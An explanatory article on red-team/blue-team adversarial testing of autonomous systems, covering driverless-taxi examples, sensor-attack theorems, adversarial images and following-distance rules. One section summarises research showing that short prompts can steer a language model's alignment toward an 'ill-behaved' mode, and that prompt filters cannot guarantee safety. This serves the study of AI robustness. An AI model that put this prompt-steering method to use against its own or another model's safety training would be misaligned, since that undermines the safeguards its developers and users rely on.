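# Adversarial testing of autonomous systems: red teams, blue teams and the limits set on the adversary

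## What adversarial testing with two teams is

Adversarial testing means testing a machine by trying to make it fail. One group, the red team, changes the machine's surroundings or the information that reaches it, looking for a situation in which the machine does something its makers had ruled out. Another group, the blue team, builds the machine, defends it and repairs what the red team breaks. The colours go back to the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. People in computer security later adopted both names, using red for those who break into an organisation's network with its permission and blue for those who defend it.

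The method has since reached driverless cars, drones and AI programs, and official guidance now recommends it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence research laboratory, calls for any serious security testing to include people who deliberately try to break the system. A red team with no limits can always find a failure, if necessary by creating conditions that no car could survive. A buyer therefore learns little from whether the red team broke the system without knowing what the team was allowed to do.

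### The terms, on one example

A driverless taxi is an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses its own actions in an environment. Ordinary cruise control is only automatic, because it holds whatever speed the driver sets. Dstl distinguishes the two by whether the system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. People want autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. Dstl includes programs that act only on other programs or on data, while the American guidebook covers only military systems that act physically.

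The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work (driving standards call it the "operational design domain"). For the taxi, it might be the streets inside the ring road, in daylight, dry or wet but not icy, at up to 50 km/h. Dstl gives the example of a car that copes with American interstates but may do badly on British country roads. That isn't a defect unless someone claimed the car could handle those roads.

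A requirement states what the system must or must not do within that domain, and a failure is a violation of a requirement written before the test. If the requirement is "never pass a pedestrian at less than one metre", a taxi that passes at 80 centimetres has failed even if nobody is hurt. If a lorry runs into the back of a taxi stopped at a red light, the taxi may not have violated any requirement.

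Good requirements are hard to write. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records an October 2019 workshop on autonomous systems sponsored by the US Computing Community Consortium. There, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn showed a video of autonomous driving in Singapore. Even in quiet hours, the car had to break traffic rules, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round an illegally parked vehicle. If "never cross a solid line" were an absolute requirement, a red team could produce a failure every time by parking a van in the car's way, and would learn nothing about safety. She therefore asked for requirements to be ranked, so that the car breaks the less important one when it cannot meet them all.

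In the taxi's case, the red team might park a van so that it hides a crossing, or put tape on a stop sign. The blue team is the engineers who trained the taxi's vision software and who will add a sensor or change the braking rule when the tape fools the software. Lenore Zuck pointed out at the workshop that a system that does nothing is perfectly safe. The requirements therefore have to cover service as well as safety, for example by setting a maximum journey time, so that the blue team cannot win by keeping the taxi in the garage.

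The adversary model is a document that sets out what the red team may do, know and use. The company's model might allow two parked vehicles, one pedestrian who moves no faster than a running adult, and forty hours in a simulator, but forbid any contact with the taxi's computers. An adversary who must stay within such limits is called a bounded adversary.

Finally, the assurance case is the structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptable for a given use. Here the use is carrying passengers inside the ring road by day, and the evidence includes simulator runs, driving logs and the report of the red team, which searches systematically for evidence against the system. Dstl insists that an assurance case needs evidence both for and against the system, and adds that anyone who finds no evidence against it has probably not looked hard enough.

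### Why ordinary testing falls short

An ordinary test checks one function against a pass mark, which works well for a brake or a door lock. For conventional software, engineers also measure coverage, or how much of the code the tests run, and the aviation software standard DO-178C builds on this measure. Coverage does not work for a neural network, a program that learns to recognise things from examples. The safety panel in Humphrey and colleagues pointed out that a single test case can satisfy the coverage rule for a neural network and reveal almost nothing about whether it classifies images correctly. Every picture passes through much the same arithmetic, whether the answer is right or wrong.

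Serious failures are rare, so driving the car around and waiting for one, the natural alternative to adversarial testing, is slow. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told the workshop that road testing by brute force finds the easy cases and would need more than a billion miles. Another speaker, Kevin Dopart, put the interval between errors in today's human-driven system at 200 years. The notes do not make clear what counts as an error, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. At that rate, a fleet of 100 taxis that equalled human drivers would have one error every two years, and the company would have changed the software many times by then.

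What appears on the streets also changes. Koopman's example was the yearly convention in Pittsburgh where people walk about in full animal costumes. He also listed blind spots of Mask R-CNN, a widely used program for finding objects in images. It missed people whose clothes resembled the background, children standing next to adults, and bare legs, the last perhaps because the training pictures dated from winter. Because these failures follow patterns, a red team can look for them. A random sample of street scenes from January contains hardly any bare legs, but a team that suspects the weakness can repeatedly send pedestrians in shorts past the car.

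Developers can also learn a test set. If the company adjusts the taxi until it passes all of a fixed set of 10,000 simulated scenes, the score rises whether or not the driving improves. Dstl compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam with the answers, and warns that a system tuned to score as high as possible on one test set may do worse in use. The Department of Defense asks for test data that are independent of the training data and regularly updated as conditions and threats change. A red team goes further, because it can choose its next scene after watching how the system handled the last one.

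The guidebook also describes the testing of a drone controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but before the test flights, a team of experts systematically examined how the aircraft, its software and its human operators could cause a dangerous state. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The analysis was done on paper, without a red team, but it is still decent evidence that looking for ways a system could go wrong turns up problems that checking for compliance misses.

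### Bad luck and deliberate attack

A red team can stand in for bad luck, such as glare, a worn lane marking or a child behind a van, or for somebody who wants the taxi to crash. Dstl separates the two when it sorts the inputs that a program may receive in use. Its "failure domain" holds inputs that arise when a related part breaks, such as pictures from a faulty camera, and its "adversarial domain" holds inputs that arise under deliberate attack. Bad luck is broader than the failure domain, because most of it comes from the weather and other road users. One participant at the 2019 workshop remarked that nature is an adversary for a lot of problems.

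The difference matters because an attacker can deliberately create a combination of conditions that would rarely occur by chance. Suppose that low sun dazzles the taxi's cameras on one trip in 100, a lane marking has worn away on one in 200, and a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out on one in 500. If the three are independent, they coincide on one trip in ten million. A company that runs 10,000 trips a day would meet the combination about once in three years, and might reasonably decide to test other things first. But an attacker who has noticed that the combination defeats the taxi can choose an hour when the sun is low, paint over the marking and send out the pedestrian, as often as they like. Howard Shrobe, who led the workshop's security panel, similarly complained that defenders usually assume an attack on a single target, while a skilled attacker goes after several at the same time.

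Limits for bad luck therefore concern which conditions occur in the operating domain, how severe they get and how often they coincide. Limits for an attacker concern knowledge, access, equipment, time and money. Neither list can replace the other. No attacker could afford to cover a whole city in fog, but the weather does so several times a year. A competent attacker can forge a perfectly formatted radio message in an evening, but one will practically never arise by chance. A company that tested against a single adversary blending the two would leave out either the fog or the forged message.

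Attackers are harder to model than weather or traffic, for which there are records to count, because nobody has statistics on attackers who have not tried yet. Miroslav Pajic told the security panel that any work in open environments has to start from a model of the attacker. Alwyn Goodloe asked how one would validate such a model, and the panel's summary acknowledges that this is extremely difficult.

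Some cases fall in between, such as a pedestrian who has learned that the taxis always give way and walks out in front of them to save half a minute. The pedestrian means no harm, but Dstl warns that people could game a purely "benevolent" design until it no longer does its job. It is also often hard to identify the cause from the symptom alone. A blank camera image may be due to a loose cable or a laser pointer. John Launchbury observed at the workshop that the physical world is so noisy that unusual behaviour is hard to tell from malicious behaviour.

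### Where the proposal came from

Red teams had attacked autonomous machines before 2019, notably in a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, that hardened an unmanned Boeing helicopter against hackers. The idea of basing a general assurance contest on two teams came up at the October 2019 workshop, in a breakout group of eleven people looking for challenge problems that would advance the field. One speaker said that it is always easy to find some corner case that breaks a system: "If the adversary is unbounded the adversary always wins." Humphrey and colleagues identify him only as "Ashley", very likely the organiser Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He wanted a public competition like a DARPA grand challenge, but about assurance, and suggested testing for violations of some specialised set of bounds.

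The group immediately saw a problem with this. Signe Redfield, who works on the verification of autonomous systems, doubted that anyone present could write the specification, and said she could not write one even for something as basic as avoiding objects. Humphrey said that developers have an incentive problem, because they want to hear that the probability of failure is small, not that a tester has found ten bugs. A red team is good at finding bugs but poorly placed to show that failure is unlikely, because it deliberately picks difficult cases. The group did not settle whether entrants should build the systems or only look for problems in systems that the organisers supplied; Ashley thought either was possible. In the outline presented when the groups reported back, a blue team creates an autonomous system with some balance of performance, and red teams manipulate conditions to cause violations.

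The notes contain little more than this. The consortium's staff took them informally while people were talking, and they have misspelt names and unfinished sentences. They show that somebody made the proposal and gave a reason for limiting the adversary, but they contain no rules for choosing the limits. The group named writing a proposal for a small "seedling" effort as its next step.

The workshop was the first of three events that led to *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report that took a year's work by over 100 members of the research community, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). *Assured Autonomy* states that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the models of faults and threats. Whoever makes the argument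 has to state what it does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to a shift in that context. A pass against a red team that could only move pedestrians and vans is therefore no evidence of how the taxi would respond to lasers.

According to the same report, the environments of autonomous systems have no clear boundaries, may change abruptly and may contain adversaries. So the limits in an adversary model apply only to the red team. Topcu and colleagues would therefore replace the sequence "design, verify, deploy" with one in which verification is provisional and engineers keep checking the assumptions while the system is in use.

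### The steps of a test

Put in order, a two-team test of the taxi runs as follows.

1. Requirement. The company writes down what the taxi must always or never do, and ranks the rules for situations in which it cannot keep them all.
2. Limits. It writes one adversary model for ordinary conditions and another for attackers, before anybody has seen a result. Limits that arrive afterwards can excuse any embarrassing failure.
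3. Teams. It decides who plays red and who plays blue, what each side gets to know about the other's work, and who referees.
4. Search. The red team looks for situations inside the limits in which the taxi breaks a requirement, mostly in simulation, where a collision injures nobody, and then on a closed track.
5. Judgement. The referee checks that the red team kept to its limits and that the taxi really broke the requirement. The referee also asks whether a competent driver would have avoided the failure. If a child appears two metres in front of a car at 50 km/h, the car reaches the child in about a seventh of a second, and no driver could have stopped.
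6. Claim. The company enters the result in the assurance case, together with the operating domain, the adversary model, the software version and the amount of searching that the red team did.
7. Revision. The blue team repairs what failed and the red team searches again, since a repair can open a new weakness. The limits change too: if a taxi on the street meets a flooded underpass that the adversary model left out, the company adds flooding to the model and goes back to step 2.

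## Why an adversary without limits always finds a failure

Nobody at the 2019 workshop disputed or argued for the remark that an unbounded adversary always wins. The argument for it has four premises.

1. The system is finite. Its sensors reach a certain distance, its computers need a certain time, and its brakes and motors produce a certain force.
2. The requirement concerns the outside world ("never hit a pedestrian"), and for any given amount of sensing, time and force, some situation demands more.
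3. The red team picks the situation after the blue team has fixed the system.
4. No situation is off limits.

Every system therefore fails in some situation, and the red team is free to choose that situation. The second premise excludes very little. A rule such as "the taxi either moves or stands still" holds under any attack, but it gives passengers no useful assurance.

The third premise matters more in some cases than in others. No car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in time for a child who appears two metres in front of it, so it makes no difference which team moves first. A doctored picture of a stop sign, however, may fool one company's software but not another's. In that case the red team needs to move second, because a blue team that knew the picture in advance could prepare for it. Repairs don't change this, because the red team moves again after each one.

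### A pedestrian at 15 metres

A car moving at speed $v$ that takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ stops after a distance of $vt + v^2/2a$. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it travels 6.9 metres during a reaction time of half a second. Braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 12.1 metres, so the car needs about 19 metres to stop.

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car has 8.1 metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, whatever the software does in that half second and afterwards. Faster software helps, but even with no reaction time the car needs 12 metres to stop, so the red team can move the pedestrian to 10 metres and the car hits them at 21 km/h. Swerving might also help, but the red team can block it with parked vans on one side and a lorry on the other.

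The blue team's remaining option is to make the car drive more slowly. The car can stop within 15 metres at 43 km/h, within 10 metres at 33 km/h, within 5 metres at 21 km/h, and within 2 metres only below 11 km/h. At any speed above zero, some distances are too short to stop in, and a taxi that never moves fails its service requirement.

Todd Humphreys, who spoke on the workshop's security panel, said that self-driving cars face a choice to "cooperate, crawl, or crash". In his example, recorded by Humphrey and colleagues, a car at a green light pulls out to pass a bus and hits a pedestrian hidden by the bus. A vehicle across the street had a clear view and could have sent a warning. Humphreys thought that cars would have to share such data or drive uncomfortably slowly, below about 25 mph (40 km/h), to reach the very low risk he wanted. But sharing data gives an adversary something new to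 manipulate. John Launchbury pointed out that he could send false data to make other cars move out of his way.

### Five sensors, three of them false

Mathematicians can calculate exactly how much false data one class of machines can tolerate. Suppose the taxi has five speed sensors and an attacker controls two of them. The true speed is 50 km/h, and the sensors read 50, 50, 50, 30 and 30. If at most two sensors can be false, the taxi's software can work out that the true speed is 50, because a true speed of 30 would require three false sensors. If the attacker can control up to three, the same readings fit both a true speed of 50 with two false sensors and a true speed of 30 with three. No software can tell these cases apart, because its input is identical in both, so any speed it chooses will be wrong in at least one of them.

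Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) turned this into a general condition in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They describe the machine by a state $x$, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The state changes at each time step according to $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, where the matrix $A$ describes how the machine moves. The sensors report $y_t = Cx_t + e_t$, where the matrix $C$ describes how the readings depend on the state and $e_t$ is the attack. The attack is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one.

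Take two possible states and call the difference between them $z$. Some sensors would at some time read differently in the two states, and others would read the same throughout. Software can recover the true state despite $q$ corrupted sensors exactly when, for every nonzero $z$, more than $2q$ sensors respond to the difference:

$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2q$$

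Here "supp" stands for the set of sensors with a nonzero entry, and $T$ is the number of times the software has taken readings.

If only $2q$ sensors respond to the difference between two states, they can be divided into two groups of $q$. In the first state, the attacker makes one group report what it would report in the second, and in the second state, the attacker makes the other group report what it would report in the first. Both states then produce the same readings. Conversely, if two states can produce the same readings with $q$ false sensors in each, their true readings differ on at most $2q$ sensors.

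The condition can be stricter than the number of sensors suggests. If a taxi has five sensors but only three respond to its sideways position in the lane, it can tolerate only one false sensor when it estimates that position, because tolerating two would require at least five sensors that respond to it. Taking measurements over time can help, since a position sensor cannot reveal speed from one reading, but it can from two. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, every sensor eventually responds to every difference, and the system can then correct $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$ false sensors out of $p$. This is always less than half, such as two out of five or three out of seven.

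Fawzi and colleagues largely rule out the possibility that the taxi could drive safely without knowing its true state. They show that if no software can recover the machine's state despite the attacks, no controller can stabilise the machine despite them.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting for it. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the example of a machine with seven sensors in which every difference between states shows up on at least five. An attacker has to corrupt three sensors to make the true state unrecoverable, but five to go undetected. If three or four sensors are false, the software can detect the attack and stop the machine, even though it can't recover the true state. In the taxi with five speed sensors, an attacker would have to corrupt all five to go undetected.

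These results assume a linear machine, readings without noise and a set of corrupted sensors that stays the same over time. Real cars meet none of these assumptions exactly, but the basic problem, that two different states can produce the same readings, doesn't depend on them. The attacks are also realistic. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers showing that non-invasively feeding false signals to the speed sensors of anti-lock brakes can make drivers lose control of their cars.

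### Small changes to pictures

The braking and sensor cases involve large interventions. Researchers have argued that an adversary can defeat an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, even when restricted to tiny changes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture with $n$ brightness values, each between 0 and 1, as a point in a cube with $n$ dimensions. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. In many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not small. The effect is easiest to see on a sphere. The northern half of the Earth, extended by a strip that reaches 0.1 radians (about six degrees) south of the equator, covers 55% of the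 surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same extension increases the covered share from 50% to at least 99.6%.

Now take a label whose region fills at most half of the cube. All the other labels together fill at least half, so almost every point of the cube is a short step away from one of them, and this includes almost every point inside the region itself. The theorem makes this precise. Draw a random picture from the class. With a probability of at least

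$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

the classifier either already gets it wrong or can be made to get it wrong by a change of size $\epsilon$, measured as straight-line distance in the cube. The number $U_c$ is the highest density of the class. It equals 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube and grows as they crowd together.

With $U_c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is above 99.9%. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and a change of size 1 can mean shifting each value by less than 2% of its range, which hardly anybody would notice. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary who may alter only a few pixels, by any amount. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with $U_c = 1$, changing 300 of the 10,000 pixels is enough in more than 99.9% of cases. But the 300 pixels may be scattered anywhere,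 so this doesn't prove that a strip of tape would be enough.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on $U_c$, because real pictures are not spread evenly like noise. Suppose that all pictures of a class use only the darker half of each brightness range and are spread evenly within it. Then $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits, and the bound guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ exceeds 18, which is equivalent to shifting every value by a third of its range. Anyone would notice a change that large.

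*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the same objection in geometric terms. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary, but this does not explain why small changes fool classifiers if natural pictures are all near the centre.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines when a classifier can resist small adversarial changes. People recognise objects quite reliably under such changes, so robust classifiers for natural pictures seem to exist. The paper proves that if a classifier resists changes of size $\epsilon$, at least one class must have nearly all its pictures in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This concentration is not sufficient, because two classes, such as cats and dogs, might concentrate in the same region. But if the classes concentrate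 in different regions, and few pictures of one class lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's region, then a robust classifier exists. In the paper's example, one class lies in a small cap around a point on a sphere, and its density grows without limit towards that point. This makes $U_c$ infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues no longer rules out a robust classifier, and a flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes robustly.

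The two papers don't contradict each other, because one concerns spread-out data and the other crowded data. Pal and colleagues also prove only that a robust classifier exists and don't, in general, show how to build it. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers several attempts to estimate how crowded real picture collections are, and so which case applies to them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) puts such measurements into the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues point to large differences between collections. Handwritten digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels and small colour photographs have nearly the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, yet classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety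 of the photographs. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and how one measures a change.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier must label every input, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know". But the adversary can then alter pictures to produce that answer, and a taxi that stops whenever its classifier gives it will stop often.

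All of this concerns small changes. If the adversary may make changes of any size, no theorem is needed to show that a failure exists, because they can replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a tree. The classifier then correctly labels the new picture "tree", but the picture still counts as an adversarial example under the formal definition. The test is therefore meaningful only if the size of the change is limited.

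### Longer and longer prompts

A language model is a program that continues a text. Developers train it to avoid certain kinds of output, a process called alignment. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) asked whether there is always a prompt, the text a user supplies, that undoes this training.

They treat the model as a mixture of two writers, a well-behaved one and an ill-behaved one:

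$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the ill-behaved writer may be very small. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the prompt consists of sentences that the ill-behaved writer would be much more likely to produce, the model's continuation will increasingly resemble that writer's. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how different the two writers are. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour score to within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved writer's or below, with a length in sentences of

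$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Behaviour scores run from −1 to +1. The paper's experiments suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 18 and $\beta$ is 5, the ill-behaved writer starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and after four sentences the odds are roughly seven to one in its favour. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a little over four sentences. Training that made the ill-behaved writer a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences to that number.

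Other defences also increase the required length of an attack slowly. If the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence. A fixed opening text that tells the model to behave well forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and pull the model back towards good behaviour, so the attacker again has to write more.

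The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved writer has some weight, remains distinguishable from the other however long the text gets, and behaves badly after every prompt. It also assumes that the developer does not change the model's internal numbers while it is in use. If training removed the behaviour entirely, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length can also protect the model, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt before it misbehaves. However, they conjecture, with some evidence, that the usual training with human feedback makes the ill-behaved writer rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt again.

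An attacker cannot extract the ill-behaved writer from a real model and copy its sentences. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 model to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary version. The ordinary version turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though disagreeableness is very different from more serious behavior such as helping with a crime.

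*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines filters that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. It proves that no such filter can make every output strictly safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and preserves the model's usefulness. Roughly, a filter that leaves harmless prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged some prompts on the border between harmless and harmful, because these are arbitrarily similar to harmless ones. The proof does not cover better training, a different architecture, or a filter that sacrifices usefulness.

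### What it costs to find a failure

The argument proves that a failure exists, but not that anybody could find it with realistic effort, that it is at all likely in use, or that the system is to blame. In the example of the pedestrian at 15 metres, no software could have stopped the car in time from 50 km/h, although the system might still be to blame for driving at that speed past a parked van.

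A failure can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Suppose the taxi company can stop any of its cars by radio, with a command protected by a secret key of 128 random bits. A failure certainly exists, since an attacker who guesses the key can stop the whole fleet. But trying every key at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. Shafahi and colleagues similarly acknowledge that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute.

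Howard Shrobe replied at the workshop that nobody can prove a complex system is absolutely safe, but one can build something safe enough. He thought it was probably good enough to show that finding a flaw would take "a superhuman effort".

This reply shifts the question from whether a flaw exists to how much effort it takes to find. That is an improvement, but the effort is hard to establish. Engineers reason about complex systems through simplified descriptions, and Shrobe himself warned that these can hide critical problems. Launchbury's example was Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on computer processors that anyone reasoning only about the processor's official behaviour would miss. He said nobody worried about them while they were theoretical. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues recount how other researchers broke a series of image-classifier defences that had appeared at a single 2018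 conference. So if nobody has found a flaw yet, that is weak evidence that finding one is hard.

The effort needed to find a failure also changes over time. Launchbury described a DARPA contest in which one program wrote an attack and used it to steal data from a second machine, while a third machine detected the attack, worked out how it functioned and patched itself, all within 20 minutes. "Superhuman" is a poor measure of effort once machines do the searching. Once a flaw has been found, using it again may also take far less effort, as when amateurs beat top Go-playing programs with a strategy that another program had discovered.

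Shrobe's standard also applies only to attackers, since bad weather makes no effort.

### What proof can exclude

Once the adversary has limits, mathematics can help the blue team as well. The sensor theorem guarantees that a taxi with five speed sensors can recover its true speed as long as at most two are false, whatever those two report and whenever they report it. A red team could test for years without covering every pattern of false readings, and the proof makes that search unnecessary. If the five sensors are identical, the taxi can just take the middle reading. In general, the best possible method takes too long to compute for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster one, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

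Something similar is possible on a smaller scale for classifiers, where a certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the label given to a particular picture. Pal and colleagues construct certificates for handwritten digits. Their method and randomised smoothing, an established one, each cover some changes that the other does not. Neither protects against an adversary who makes changes outside the stated set.

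A proof holds only within the limits it assumes. If three of the five speed sensors run the same faulty software library, one break-in corrupts all three, and a guarantee that covers two corrupted sensors no longer applies. This is a realistic worry because, as Shrobe warns, modern software uses dozens of outside libraries. Similarly, a company can prove that its car stops for every pedestrian who appears at least 19 metres ahead, but the car needs 31 metres on a wet road that halves its braking rate.

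### What is left of the argument

An unlimited red team is equally certain to break a good taxi and a bad one, so a failure in its test is no evidence that the taxi is bad. A buyer who gave the taxi even odds of being good before the test should give it the same odds afterwards.

An adversary with tight limits does not always win. It always wins if it can falsify three of five sensors, but not if it can falsify only two. For images, whether it always wins depends on how crowded the data are, and for language models, on whether the model retains any of the bad behaviour and how long a prompt can be.

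The useful result is how much the adversary needed to cause a failure. One taxi may misjudge its speed when a single sensor gives false readings, and another only when three do. An unlimited red team can make both fail, while a red team limited to two sensors can make only the first fail. Before the test, somebody has to decide how many false sensors the taxi should withstand, or how close a pedestrian it should be able to handle.

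## Setting the limits for ordinary users and conditions

Suppose the company extends its taxi service to a motorway, and the red team plays an ordinary driver in the car in front of the taxi. The limit on the red team's braking could be the hardest braking that is physically possible, the hardest that a driver should reasonably foresee, or the hardest that happens often enough to matter.

### Possible, foreseeable or probable

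A physical limit is useful because nobody has to guess how people behave. Tyres and road surfaces determine how hard a car can brake, and engineers can measure this on a track. A taxi that passes a test at this limit has coped with the worst that reckless, drunk or unconscious drivers could do, and the company cannot leave out a behaviour because it is inconvenient.

No self-driving taxi can pass a test in which the adversary may make other road users do anything. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. If one of them swerved into it, it would have nowhere to go. A car on any motorway with more than two lanes ends up in this position sooner or later, so a car that had to avoid it could not use those roads.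 *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also describes avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision as "neither meaningful nor possible".

Human drivers manage because they assume other people will behave reasonably. They expect the car in front to brake suddenly, but not to reverse towards them at speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues connect this with the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. A limit based on what is reasonably foreseeable fits the way courts already judge drivers, and it lets the taxi drive normally. It can also be combined with a limit based on physics. In a method described in the 2018 paper, Althoff and colleagues calculate every place another road user could reach, but leave out behaviour for which that road user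 alone would be to blame.

A collision injures the taxi's passengers just as badly when it is entirely somebody else's fault, and people do occasionally reverse on motorways. "Reasonable" also has no fixed meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning depends on social norms, which change over time and become clearer only as courts decide cases.

A probability limit avoids the argument about blame. The company counts how often each behaviour occurs and leaves out of the test only those rare enough to accept. Wrong-way drivers belong in the test if the fleet will meet them often enough, whoever is at fault. But the most dangerous behaviours are usually the rarest, so the company has few cases to count. Someone also has to decide what "rare enough" means, which amounts to deciding how many injuries are acceptable.

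In practice the rules work best together. Foreseeability is a decent guide to which kinds of behaviour the red team may use, probability to how extreme each behaviour may be, and physics to the values no red team should exceed.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that defines reasonable care numerically. It starts from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. It then turns each rule into a calculation based on worst-case assumptions.

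For a car that follows another in the same lane, the assumptions are:

- The front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.
- The rear car responds within a time $\rho$. Until then it may even speed up, but by no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$.
- The rear car then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.25 metres before braking and reaches 31 m/s. It needs another $31^2/(2 \times 4) = 120.1$ metres to stop, for a total of 135.4 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after $30^2/(2 \times 8) = 56.3$ metres. The gap between the cars must be at least the difference, about 79 metres.

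In general, with speeds $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front car, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

A negative result counts as zero. If the company assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the front car needs 75 metres to stop and the gap shrinks to about 60 metres. The table gives the gap for several limits, and the number of cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept that gap.

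| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 s | 1,130 |
| No limit | 135 m | 4.5 s | 770 |

If the requirement is to keep the RSS distance, the taxi following at 70 metres passes when the assumed limit is 6 m/s² and fails when the limit is 8 m/s², although nothing about the taxi has changed.

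The last row treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still. This has some basis, because a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost at once, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such a rule does not allow a normal flow of traffic. A higher limit makes the model true more often and the driving more defensive, so they want regulators to set the values.

If the assumption is wrong and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a taxi keeping the 60-metre gap may hit it at about 44 km/h. This is the worst case, in which the taxi speeds up first and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 5 m/s² it would stop in time. The assumptions about the taxi therefore matter as much as those about other drivers. A taxi that could guarantee 6 m/s² would need only 39 metres behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s². If a wet road halves the original braking figures, to 2 m/s² for the taxi and 4 m/s²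 for the front car, the required gap grows to 143 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. The following car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond as above, and the safe distance is defined so that this response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The same argument applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

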